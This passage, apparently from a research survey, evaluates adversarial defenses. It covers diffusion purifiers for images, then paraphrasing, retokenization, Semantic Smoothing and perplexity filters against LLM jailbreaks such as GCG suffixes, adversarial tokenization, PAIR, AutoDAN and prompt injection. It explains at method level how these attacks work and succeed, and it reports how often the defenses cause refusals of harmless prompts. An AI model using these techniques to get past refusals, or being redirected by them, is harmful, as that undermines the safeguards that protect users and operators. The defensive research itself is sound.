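Whether those extra tries should count depends on the application. Kassis and colleagues point out that someone sending spam or phishing messages can keep resubmitting the same image, while a login system may block a user after ten attempts. Their strictest score purifies the image ten times at each step of the attack and counts a single misclassification as a success for the attacker. This stricter scoring accounts for part of the drop from 46% to 17%. Better gradients also contributed, since an earlier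 attack reduced the figure only to 36.9% under the same scoring.

Taking a majority vote over ten purifications raised DiffPure's accuracy to 39.5% by making the defense less dependent on luck. It also multiplies the computation needed for a defense that Nie and colleagues acknowledged was already too slow for real-time use. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255 and a vote over eight purifications, two diffusion purifiers kept between 30% and 33% accuracy. When a single mistake was enough for the attack to succeed, they kept between 12% and 21%.

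The gap between these scores suggests that much of the robustness comes from randomness. When Nie and colleagues (2022) replaced the random denoising process with a version that adds no fresh noise, accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, but robust accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested the role of randomness more directly by letting the attacker know the purifier's random choices. They concluded that diffusion purifiers rely mostly on randomness to avoid the effective attack directions and lack the ability to remove adversarial changes.

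This undercuts the original explanation of why DiffPure should work, which was that the diffusion model would pull any input back toward natural images, where the classifier is reliable. Kassis and colleagues object that the model is itself a neural network whose input the attacker controls. An attacker with accurate gradients can choose a change that leads the denoising process toward an image the classifier gets wrong, so that the purifier helps produce the adversarial image.

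MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, extended the original idea by generating its output entirely from noise and using the input only to guide the process, so no part of the attacker's image passes through directly. Its designers reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack. Kassis and colleagues traced this figure to a software default. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do unless configured to. The original attack therefore had no useful gradient to follow. With the missing part restored and 128 random purifications per step, accuracy fell to 25.8% under majority vote and 2.7% when a single mistake counted as a successful attack. This was gradient masking again, but caused by the testing software rather than the purifier's design.

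### An attack outside the norm limit

In all the results so far, the attacker could change each pixel only by a limited amount. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack with a different limit, so its results don't belong in the same table. It uses LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look by comparing how a trained neural network responds to them. The attacker may change pixel values by any amount as long as the LPIPS score stays below 0.05, because earlier work had found differences at that level hard for people to notice.

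Ordinary attacks alter each pixel separately, which produces fine-grained patterns that DiffPure's added noise easily covers. Kassis and colleagues instead pass the image through a chain of adjustable filters, which blend each pixel with its neighbors. The attacker optimizes separate blending weights for each pixel, along with a direct change to the image. This produces a smooth change across whole regions, and much more of it survives the noise.

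Under this attack, DiffPure and GDMP had between 0% and 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. DiffPure followed by an adversarially trained classifier was no more accurate, at 0.8%.

These results count against the claim that DiffPure protects against unfamiliar kinds of attack, which Nie and colleagues presented as a main advantage over adversarial training. They had tested one such attack, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colors, and DiffPure kept 55% accuracy. Against smooth changes, it has almost no protection if LPIPS is a fair measure of what people notice. The results don't show that DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 falls to zero, because many of the adversarial images probably exceed that limit.

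### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether an attacker needs access to the purifier. They optimized adversarial images against one simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tried the same images on eight others: DiffPure, MimicDiffusion, three newer diffusion purifiers, JPEG compression and two blurring filters. With changes limited to 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

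The attack was ordinary PGD, with 40 steps and five random purifications per step. The test used 500 images that every system had labeled correctly beforehand, so none of the successes were mistakes the systems would have made anyway. However, every purifier fed the same undefended classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. A defender with a private classifier might do better. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks between ordinary classifiers of different designs at the same limit, even the best method succeeded only 14.3% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence about keeping a purifier secret than about keeping a whole system secret.

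Wang and colleagues rate BPDA with the identity function as ineffective against diffusion purifiers, although it works well against compression defenses. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure likewise kept 81.5% accuracy under BPDA but only 46.8% under their surrogate attack. BPDA exposed the early purifiers in 2018, but a designer who tests a diffusion purifier only with BPDA is now likely to overestimate its robustness.

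This is because the two kinds of purifier respond differently to small changes. JPEG rounds the numbers that describe each small block of the image. Rounding follows the identity function on average, which is enough for the attack to work.

A diffusion purifier doesn't follow the identity function even on average. Consider a simplified case where natural images follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $s$ in a given direction. If the purifier adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ (measured relative to the faded image) and then removes it as well as possible, a small change in that direction comes out multiplied by

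$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

If natural images vary ten times as much as the noise in that direction, the factor is 0.99 and the change survives. If they vary a tenth as much, the factor is 0.01 and the change almost disappears. An attacker who uses the identity function treats the factor as 1 everywhere, and so puts much of the limited change into fine patterns that the purifier will erase. An attacker with the true gradient, or a good approximation such as the three-step purifier, puts the change where it will survive. Smooth changes over large areas are typically in the directions where natural images vary most, which also helps explain the success of the low-frequency attack.

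### Purifiers that have held up so far

Some recent purifiers have kept more of their accuracy under attack, though most of the evidence comes from their designers. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report that their method keeps more accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers under adaptive attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. TARO adjusts the image repeatedly instead of running the denoising process from start to finish. Before each adjustment, it denoises copies of the image at two or three different noise levels. The noisiest copy gives a rough version with less of the attacker's change, and the others supply detail. TARO then moves the image toward a combination of the denoised copies.

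Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO with DiffBreak and with PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, each averaged over random choices. They attacked the purifier and classifier together and included the gradients through TARO's repeated adjustments. They found that omitting those gradients can greatly inflate the measured accuracy of this kind of purifier, and the same sort of error had inflated MimicDiffusion's results. Their tests were broader than those most earlier designers ran on their own purifiers. TARO was less successful against attacks limited by straight-line distance than against those limited per pixel, and Wesego and Rooshenas suggest adding a model of the attacker's changes to improve it. DiffPure's designers had also used what they considered strong adaptive attacks, so TARO's results need confirmation from people trying to break it.

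The evidence for the realistic compressors in *Keep It Real* is different because the researchers deliberately attacked them. These models replace the detail lost in compression with plausible invented detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree. Two of the compressors have a realism setting, so its effect can be measured within the same model. On ImageNet at 4/255, raising the setting increased accuracy under the strongest attacks from 26.7% to 39.0% for one compressor and from 16.3% to 34.5% for the other. Accuracy with JPEG was 5.2%.

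Accuracy also fell steadily as the limit grew, to about 21% at 8/255 and 6–8% at 16/255. A defense that only blocked the attacker's gradients might not have shown this pattern. But the attacks normally ran for only ten steps, compared with the 200 that Lee and Kim used against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. For the compressor with 39.0% accuracy, the researchers also tried only PGD, not their more specialized attacks. No attack in the study reduced accuracy with these compressors to near zero at 4/255, but the classifier still got most images wrong.

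Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, applied diffusion purifiers to a newer setting, AI agents that read a screen and act on it. In one task, the agent had to choose the right product from five on a web page after an attacker altered the photo of a wrong one. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable. A diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 pages. JPEG compression, added noise and reduced color depth kept at most 40.0% when set to do no more damage to ordinary pages than the purifier did.

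The purifier had to work at the screen's full resolution. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink an image to the size their model was trained on, which can make small text unreadable. In a second task, where the agent answered questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image before purifying it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 35.7 percentage points. Dividing the image into overlapping tiles and purifying each at full size lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points.

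The 85.0% was measured against an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the purifier. Lin and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that optimizes through the defense for 60 steps. They continued it to 180 steps to see whether it had converged. They also gave the attacker a larger limit and confirmed that accuracy didn't rise, since a working attack should never do worse with more freedom. They treat accuracy under this attack as an upper bound on robustness. The 85.0% isn't even an upper bound for an attacker who knows about the purifier. It is closest in kind to the gray-box results that Guo and colleagues reported for quilting and total variance minimization in 2017.

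## How do paraphrasing and retokenization work, and what do they cost?

Paraphrasing and retokenization are both meant to break attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens. In the first tests, run in 2023, paraphrasing removed nearly all the benefit of an optimized attack, and retokenization removed part of it. Both also worsened models' answers to ordinary prompts.

### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing against GCG, an attack that adds a suffix to a forbidden request. They ran 500 rounds of search for a 20-token suffix that would stop two models, Vicuna and Guanaco, from refusing. The suffix looks like gibberish, so they expected a paraphraser to keep the request but drop the suffix.

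The paraphraser was ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with its output limited to 100 tokens. The tests also included a third target model, Alpaca, which was not used in the search for the suffix. All three target models were small chat models with about seven billion parameters. The attack was static, meaning that it was not adapted to the defense.

| Model | Attack, no paraphrasing | Attack, with paraphrasing | Undisguised request, no paraphrasing |
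|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing depends on the model to refuse the request. It returned each model to roughly that model's rate of compliance with undisguised requests. On Vicuna and Guanaco, it removed at least 97% of the compliance the attack had added. Alpaca rarely refused anything, so the attack had added only one percentage point and there was almost nothing to remove. Without the last column, paraphrasing would seem to work very well on Vicuna, fairly well on Guanaco and hardly at all on Alpaca.

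Alpaca's result also suggests that ChatGPT usually kept the request when it paraphrased a prompt. Alpaca complied with 88% of the paraphrased prompts, so at least that share must still have contained a forbidden request. If ChatGPT treated the prompts for Vicuna the same way, dropped requests can explain at most 12 of the 74 points by which attack success on Vicuna fell. The rest of the fall would then have come from breaking the suffix, as Jain and colleagues had expected.

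Paraphrasing can break a suffix by turning it into a readable instruction instead of deleting it. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with GCG suffixes. The suffix disappeared in 17 cases. In the other 83, it became an instruction, such as to answer in a cheerful tone, in another language or in the form of computer code. When people saw one of the model's original responses and two paraphrases, they picked the paraphrase that matched it 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a suffix that looks meaningless to people can carry some meaning for the model, and that a paraphrase may preserve it.

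*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) extends both defenses to prompt injection by rewriting the retrieved data. An injection often combines several parts in a particular order, such as text telling the model to ignore its task followed by a new instruction. Paraphrasing is meant to disrupt that order and make the attack less effective.

### Retokenization

Most language models split text using byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large collection of text and merges it into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times and records the merges in order. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the same order.

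*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) uses the word "unrelated" as an example. The tokenizer merges "r" and "e", then "a" and "t", then "e" and "d", then "u" and "n". It then builds "ated", "rel" and "related", and merges "un" with "related" into a single token, producing the same result every time it processes the word.

BPE-dropout makes tokenization random. At each step, the tokenizer skips each available merge with probability $p$ and applies the highest-ranked merge that remains. It stops when none remain. "Unrelated" might be split into "un", "rel" and "ated", or into "un", "relat" and "ed". Setting $p$ to 0 gives the standard tokenization, and setting it to 1 gives single characters. At 40% dropout, the word stays whole at most 60% of the time, because even if the tokenizer reaches the last merge, it has a 40% chance of skipping it.

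Provilkov and colleagues used dropout to train translation models, usually at 10%, and turned it off after training. Jain and colleagues instead took models trained on standard tokenization and applied dropout to the prompts. They reasoned that an optimized suffix probably relies on particular combinations of tokens, while models should still handle ordinary text because their training data contains many misspelled and broken-up words. They tried dropout rates from 20% to 80% and found that 40% worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. In one example at 80%, Vicuna replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

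The table gives attack success at 40% dropout, averaged over four runs. A few of the rates without dropout differ by a point from those in the paraphrasing test.

| Model | Attack, standard tokens | Attack, 40% dropout | Undisguised request, standard tokens | Undisguised request, 40% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

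Retokenization was less effective than paraphrasing. With dropout on, the suffix still raised compliance over a plain request by 41 points for Vicuna and 19 points for Guanaco.

The attack wasn't working on Falcon even before the defense was applied. Jain and colleagues had not optimized the suffix for that model, which complied more often without the suffix than with it. The increase on Falcon may have happened because dropout disrupted a suffix that was lowering compliance, not because the defense failed.

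A more worrying result for a defender is that dropout raised Vicuna's compliance with undisguised requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggested that models learn to refuse harmful prompts in their usual tokenization and refuse them less reliably when the tokenization changes.

### Why unusual tokenizations can weaken refusal

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, turned that weakness into an attack. The standard Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word with tokens from the same vocabulary. A whole sentence can be split in an enormous number of ways. Geh and colleagues gave three models multiple-choice questions in tokenizations increasingly far from the standard one. Accuracy declined gradually, so the models could still understand text that was split in unfamiliar ways.

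The researchers then did the same with a forbidden request. The text was identical in every version, but the models tended to comply least with the standard tokenization. Searching for the most effective tokenization made the attack stronger. The researchers tested this on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and scored each response from 0 to 1 by how fully it helped. Llama 3 averaged 0.02 with standard tokenization, 0.07 with a GCG suffix and 0.28 with the tokenization found by the search. On Gemma 2, the tokenization attack averaged 0.15, slightly below GCG's 0.17.

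Geh and colleagues think the cause is that safety training uses far less data than the initial training on a huge body of text. The initial training teaches a model the meaning of many token sequences that it rarely or never sees as the standard form of a word. The later safety training may teach it to refuse requests mostly in their standard tokenization, so it can understand an oddly split request without recognizing that it should refuse.

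A defender can undo this attack by turning the tokens back into text and applying the standard tokenizer. Geh and colleagues consider this a complete solution if every token stands for a different piece of text. But tokenizers contain duplicates (Gemma 2's has 8,381 pairs of tokens that produce the same text), so the conversion can lose information. A service that accepts only text is already protected, because it tokenizes the text itself. People who run an open model on their own computers can skip the conversion.

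Geh and colleagues also use the term "retokenizing" for this conversion, but it does the opposite of BPE-dropout. It returns a prompt to the tokenization in which the model learned to refuse. It does nothing against a GCG suffix sent as ordinary text, which already gets the standard tokenization. Dropout can break up that suffix, but it also moves the forbidden request away from the tokenization in which the model is best at refusing it.

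Jain and colleagues speculated that using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning would teach models to refuse harmful requests however they are tokenized. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) offers some support. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1% under adversarial tokenization. After fine-tuning on random tokenizations, it fell only to 69.6%. This test measured accuracy, though, and a model that answers unusually tokenized questions correctly won't necessarily refuse harmful requests tokenized the same way.

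### Rewriting several times and voting

A single paraphrase can fail by chance. Semantic Smoothing, the defense that Ji and colleagues designed, makes several rewrites and takes a vote. It draws on seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The model answers each rewritten copy separately, and a second model, the judge, labels each response as an answer or a refusal. The outcome is the more common label:

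$$z = \mathrm{mode}\big(J(F(T_1(x))), \ldots, J(F(T_N(x)))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $T_1$ to $T_N$ are the rewrites, $F$ is the model and $J$ is the judge. The system then returns a randomly chosen response from those with the winning label.

Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of surviving each rewrite, independently of the others. With a majority vote over five rewrites, it succeeds only 16% of the time. If its chance of surviving each rewrite is 60%, it succeeds 68% of the time. Voting therefore helps when most rewrites stop the attack and hurts when most don't.

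The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but little of a fluent attack. Summarizing can remove the fictional story around a forbidden request, but also details that an ordinary user cares about. Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the rewrite for each prompt, rewarding it when the language model refused an attack or answered an ordinary prompt correctly. The network learned to favor summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for ordinary prompts.

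They tested the defense on 50 forbidden requests with GCG and two other attacks. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. AutoDAN improves handwritten jailbreaks by repeated mutation and selection. The table shows attack success for prompts made against the undefended model, so these are static attacks. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the responses to those of an older reference model on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

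| Model | Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Vicuna | One paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72.2% |
| Vicuna | Semantic Smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2 | None | 92% | 86% | 76% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2 | One paraphrase | 10% | 30% | 16% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 | Semantic Smoothing | 0% | 24% | 0% | 81.9% |

Semantic Smoothing stopped more attacks than a single paraphrase in every case, and on Vicuna it reduced quality much less. Its network was trained on other examples of GCG and PAIR, so AutoDAN is the better test of how it handles an unfamiliar attack. On Vicuna, AutoDAN had the highest success rate of the three attacks.

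Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against the defended system. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 34% and AutoDAN's was 42%, compared with 76% and 90% against the undefended model. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) later found no average benefit from Semantic Smoothing against fluent jailbreaks from public sources.

### Lost quality and extra computation

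In the 2023 tests, paraphrasing lowered AlpacaEval performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca, and by 15% for Guanaco. At 40% dropout, retokenization lowered the score from 54.4 to 47.6 for Vicuna and from 53.2 to 48.9 for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that some of the loss from paraphrasing occurred because ChatGPT, the paraphraser, occasionally answered a prompt instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

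Paraphrasing does more damage when small details matter. Ji and colleagues tested whether responses followed exact requirements, such as writing a review entirely in lower case. A single paraphrase lowered Vicuna's score from 46.8% to 29.8%. With Semantic Smoothing, the score was 44.2%, but the network had trained on other prompts from the same collection. On Llama 2, Semantic Smoothing lowered the score from 44.7% to 31.1%.

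Jain and colleagues' answer to this drawback was to paraphrase only prompts that a detector had flagged as suspicious. After a false alarm, the user would get a slightly worse response instead of none.

Newer models keep most of their performance under random tokenization, at least in English. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. The losses grew as the splits became finer. The researchers traced the models' tolerance to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to respond to a user. Before that stage, models seemed to treat the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them, producing nonsense.

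Retokenization would reduce performance more for speakers of other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages. Random tokenization lowered average performance by 23.7% for Llama 3.1, 11.4% for Qwen 3 and 9.9% for Gemma 3. English was comparatively stable, but the effect was larger in languages that the standard tokenizer already breaks into many small pieces. A dropout rate that seems harmless in English could therefore make a system much worse for other users.

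Retokenization needs no second model, but it gives the main model more tokens to process. Paraphrasing needs an extra model call that has to finish before the main model starts, so every user waits for it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a filter can instead run alongside the main model, since the system can discard the response if the filter raises an alarm. In the same paper, paraphrasing made little difference to text quality on ordinary prompts, with average scores of 0.287 without it and 0.305 with it. A smaller paraphraser might lose more detail.

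With ten copies, Semantic Smoothing needs ten rewrites, ten responses and ten judgments for each prompt. The extra copies may not add much protection. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a version that only summarizes, using attacks on models that accept both images and text. A set of attacks succeeded 81% of the time against five copies and 83% against ten, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

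Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how paraphrasing affected response time and answer quality on two more recent small models. Average response time rose from 72 to 131 seconds with Qwen 3.5 and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama 3.1. A combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness fell from about 76% to 48% on Qwen and 47% on Llama, a much larger loss than Jain and colleagues found. The prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless questions often sound dangerous, so the loss on everyday prompts may be smaller.

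### Refusals that look like robustness

Alpaca complied with 88% of the attacks after paraphrasing, while it normally complied with 95% of undisguised requests. Removing a suffix can't explain a rate below that baseline. Jain and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes recognized a harmful prompt and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. Alpaca then received the apology as its prompt, with no harmful request to answer.

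Jain and colleagues saw the paraphraser's refusal to rewrite harmful prompts as a possible second benefit, because an attack also has to get past its safety training. This makes attacks harder, but it filters the input rather than cleaning it, and an operator could use the model as a filter without rewriting anything. You can't tell from a low attack success rate whether refusal or rewriting stopped the attacks, or whether the system also refuses harmless requests.

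Attack success rate can be misleading on its own. Mia and colleagues found that paraphrasing cut average attack success on Llama 3.1 from 34% to 0.7% across nine kinds of jailbreak. But it also raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the system fully or partly refused from 8.0% to 33.2%. On Qwen 3.5, that share rose from 2.4% to 18.8%. The researchers counted refusals in the final response, so some may have come from the paraphraser and others from the main model reacting to a clumsy paraphrase.

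Some of the extra refusals also fell on prompts that should have been answered. When Mia and colleagues sent harmful XSTest prompts with no jailbreak, paraphrasing increased the share that received harmful help from 3.7% to 10.4% on Qwen and from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama. A rewrite can make a request sound more innocent than it is. The same effect can reduce refusals of harmless prompts. In *Blind, Not Weak*, summarizing softened the wording of borderline but harmless prompts, and the system refused 24% of them, compared with 26% with no defense. That advantage depended on the model behind the defense.

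Paraphrasing doesn't always cause refusals. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) examined why AI agents failed to complete their tasks in a prompt injection test. Without a defense, the agent built on Llama failed 45 times, and 87% of those failures were refusals. With paraphrasing, it failed 23 times and never refused. The agents built on Haiku and Gemini didn't refuse any tasks with paraphrasing either.

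## Why is text harder to attack by optimization than images?

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, and small steps along a gradient usually make an image more adversarial. Changing a token means replacing it with a different one, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a replacement, so text optimizers have to test huge numbers of them. A rewriter makes the search harder because it changes the attacker's tokens before the model receives them. Optimizers have improved since 2023, and some attacks now avoid the problem by not using a gradient through the defended system.

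### Gradients and whole tokens

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The loss changes smoothly with these numbers, so an attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a gradient for them, just as for pixel values. But a small step along that gradient almost never produces the embedding of another token, so the attacker is left with numbers that don't correspond to any text.

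Two early attacks, PEZ and GBDA, optimized in this continuous space anyway and converted the results into real tokens. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested both on a hard task, making a model output an exact harmful string. Neither produced any of the 100 strings on Vicuna or Llama 2. Their own attack, GCG, succeeded on 88% of the strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2.

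GCG works with real tokens throughout. It scores a suffix $s$, added to a request $x$, by the loss

$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

where $y$ is the opening of a cooperative answer. A low loss means that the model is likely to begin its answer that way, and a model that begins by agreeing usually carries on. If $e_{\text{old}}$ is the embedding of the current token at some position and $g$ is the gradient there, the estimated effect of a swap is

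$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. GCG uses the estimates only to shortlist swaps. It picks some of the shortlisted swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix to find the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats. Because GCG chooses the swap by its true loss, the gradient doesn't have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that uses a predicted gradient instead.

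The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new token, which can be wrong. For example, suppose each token's embedding is a single number, $v$, and the loss is $(v - 0.3)^2$. The current token is at 0, and the alternatives are at 0.5, 1 and 2. The gradient at 0 is −0.6, so the estimated changes in loss are −0.3, −0.6 and −1.2, and the token at 2 looks best. The true changes are −0.05, +0.40 and +2.80. Only the token at 0.5 reduces the loss, yet it has the smallest estimated improvement. If $v$ were a pixel value, the attacker could take small steps until $v$ reached 0.3.

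The same problem occurs with real embeddings. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the estimated order of GCG's shortlisted swaps with the true order. The agreement score was 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Penalizing tokens far from the current one raised the score to 0.285. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that models mishandle, restricts its search to nearby tokens for the same reason.

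That comparison covered only swaps that the gradient had already ranked highly, so it probably understates how much the gradient helps. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Helpful swaps appeared almost evenly throughout the gradient's shortlist, but those at the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient estimates also helped more often. The gradient is a noisy guide to which swaps will help, so GCG has to test many candidates.

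### What the search costs

Text is harder to attack than images even though its search space is smaller. A suffix of 20 tokens, each chosen from 32,000, has $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible versions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which gives about $10^{3780}$ allowed images. PGD works in this larger space because a single gradient gives a useful direction for all 3,072 values at once, while GCG changes one token per step. Checking every possible swap would take about 640,000 model evaluations per step, and GCG checks 512.

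Over 500 steps, that comes to 256,000 evaluations. Jain and colleagues optimized their suffix against two models together and reported 513,000 evaluations, which is the total if each gradient computation also counts as one. They estimated that such attacks took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, where a single gradient computation can be enough. Producing one suffix could take hours, even on several graphics processors.

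The gap is narrower for images behind a strong purifier. Attacking one image behind DiffPure took about 400,000 runs of the denoising network (200 attack steps, 20 purifications per step and about 100 denoising steps per purification). Each run takes far less compute than running a language model with seven billion parameters. But the image attack had to defeat a defense, while the 513,000 evaluations in the text attack were used against models with no rewriter.

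Loosening the limits on an attack also helps less with text. Raising the limit on pixel changes doesn't make an image attack harder, because every change that was allowed before is still allowed. But adding tokens to a suffix enlarges the search space, so an attacker with a fixed amount of compute can explore a smaller share of it. Jain and colleagues point out that a longer suffix may therefore be no better than a shorter one.

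### What a rewriter adds

The simplest form of BPDA treats an image purifier as the identity function, so it applies the gradient for each purified pixel to the same pixel in the original. This has no direct counterpart for paraphrasing, because a paraphrase may have 12 tokens where the prompt had 30, and in a different order. The attacker can still compute a gradient for every token of the paraphrase but doesn't know where in the prompt to apply it. If the paraphraser drops the suffix, nothing in the paraphrase corresponds to the tokens the attacker controls. Retokenization is closer to the identity function because it keeps every letter in place, but it also changes the number of tokens.

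A paraphraser also writes one token at a time, and each choice is a discrete step, like the rounding in bit-depth reduction. Swapping one token in the prompt may leave the paraphrase unchanged or change the first word and everything after it.

BPDA allows any smooth stand-in, so an attacker could try replacing each of the paraphraser's choices with a weighted mixture of tokens, for example by using Gumbel-Softmax. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gumbel-Softmax generally did worse than the paper's chosen method on a related problem, training one model to write prompts for another. GBDA, which failed in Zou and colleagues' test, also uses Gumbel-Softmax. Neither result comes from an attack on a rewriter, so a good stand-in may exist, but nobody can assume one as easily as with image purifiers.

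An attacker can test each swap on the whole system instead of using the gradient. Since the paraphraser samples its words at random, the attacker would have to average over several paraphrases, as EOT does for images. With 20 paraphrases per test, an attack that took 513,000 evaluations would take about ten million, each requiring a paraphraser call.

### A strong defense or a weak optimizer?

Jain and colleagues also tested a simpler defense, a filter that rejects suspicious prompts instead of rewriting them. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so they have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them very low probability. The filter rejected any prompt whose perplexity was above the highest value for any undisguised request in their test collection. It caught essentially every ordinary GCG attack on five models, but it also rejected about 6% of harmless prompts. A stricter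 version that checked the text in chunks of ten tokens rejected about 9% of harmless prompts.

They then let the attacker adapt by adding perplexity to the objective:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the usual GCG loss, $L_{\text{ppl}}$ measures perplexity and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the simple filter, but the 20-token attack succeeded only 32% of the time and passed the stricter filter 17% of the time. At higher values of $\alpha$, the attack did worse than an undisguised request. GCG couldn't find text that was both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues would have expected an image optimizer to handle two such goals easily, because it can adjust many more values, and adjust each one gradually.

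The filter may have been strong, or GCG may have been bad at this search. The effect of suffix length suggests that GCG's search was the problem. When the researchers shortened the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 and left the filter unchanged, attack success rose from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the stricter filter rose from 17% to 32%. The first attack therefore can't have been near the limit of what was possible.

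GCG failed to find fluent jailbreaks even though people had already written ones that worked on some models. Later attacks did produce fluent text that passes perplexity filters.

Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested directly for this kind of failure in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They took passages from Wikipedia and tried huge numbers of short token sequences in front of each one, looking for sequences that made GPT-2, an early language model, continue the passage with a very unlikely token. They then ran two existing text optimizers on problems that this search had shown to have solutions. The better one, ARCA, solved 11% of them, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. An evaluator who knew only that ARCA had failed might have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 was robust.

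Carlini and colleagues also attacked four language models that accept images. Ordinary PGD on the image made all four produce the chosen harmful text every time. The attack could change the image without limit, but only small changes were needed. The language models were therefore easy to manipulate once the attacker had a continuous input. The researchers conjectured that a better text optimizer could do the same through text alone. A month later, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG had elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from Vicuna, a model on which the older optimizers had mostly failed.

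GCG has some of the same weaknesses as its predecessors. Cardoso and colleagues found that a fluency penalty made GCG worse at their task too, and that its results depended heavily on chance. Runs that started from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the strongest activation seen in ordinary text. PGD gave much more consistent results in Mądry and colleagues' tests on images. A failed GCG attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack, even when the gradients are useful.

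So the perplexity experiment mostly showed that the optimizer was weak. The same explanation could apply to paraphrasing, since Jain and colleagues' main paraphrasing results came from GCG suffixes that weren't optimized against the paraphraser.

### Better optimizers since 2023

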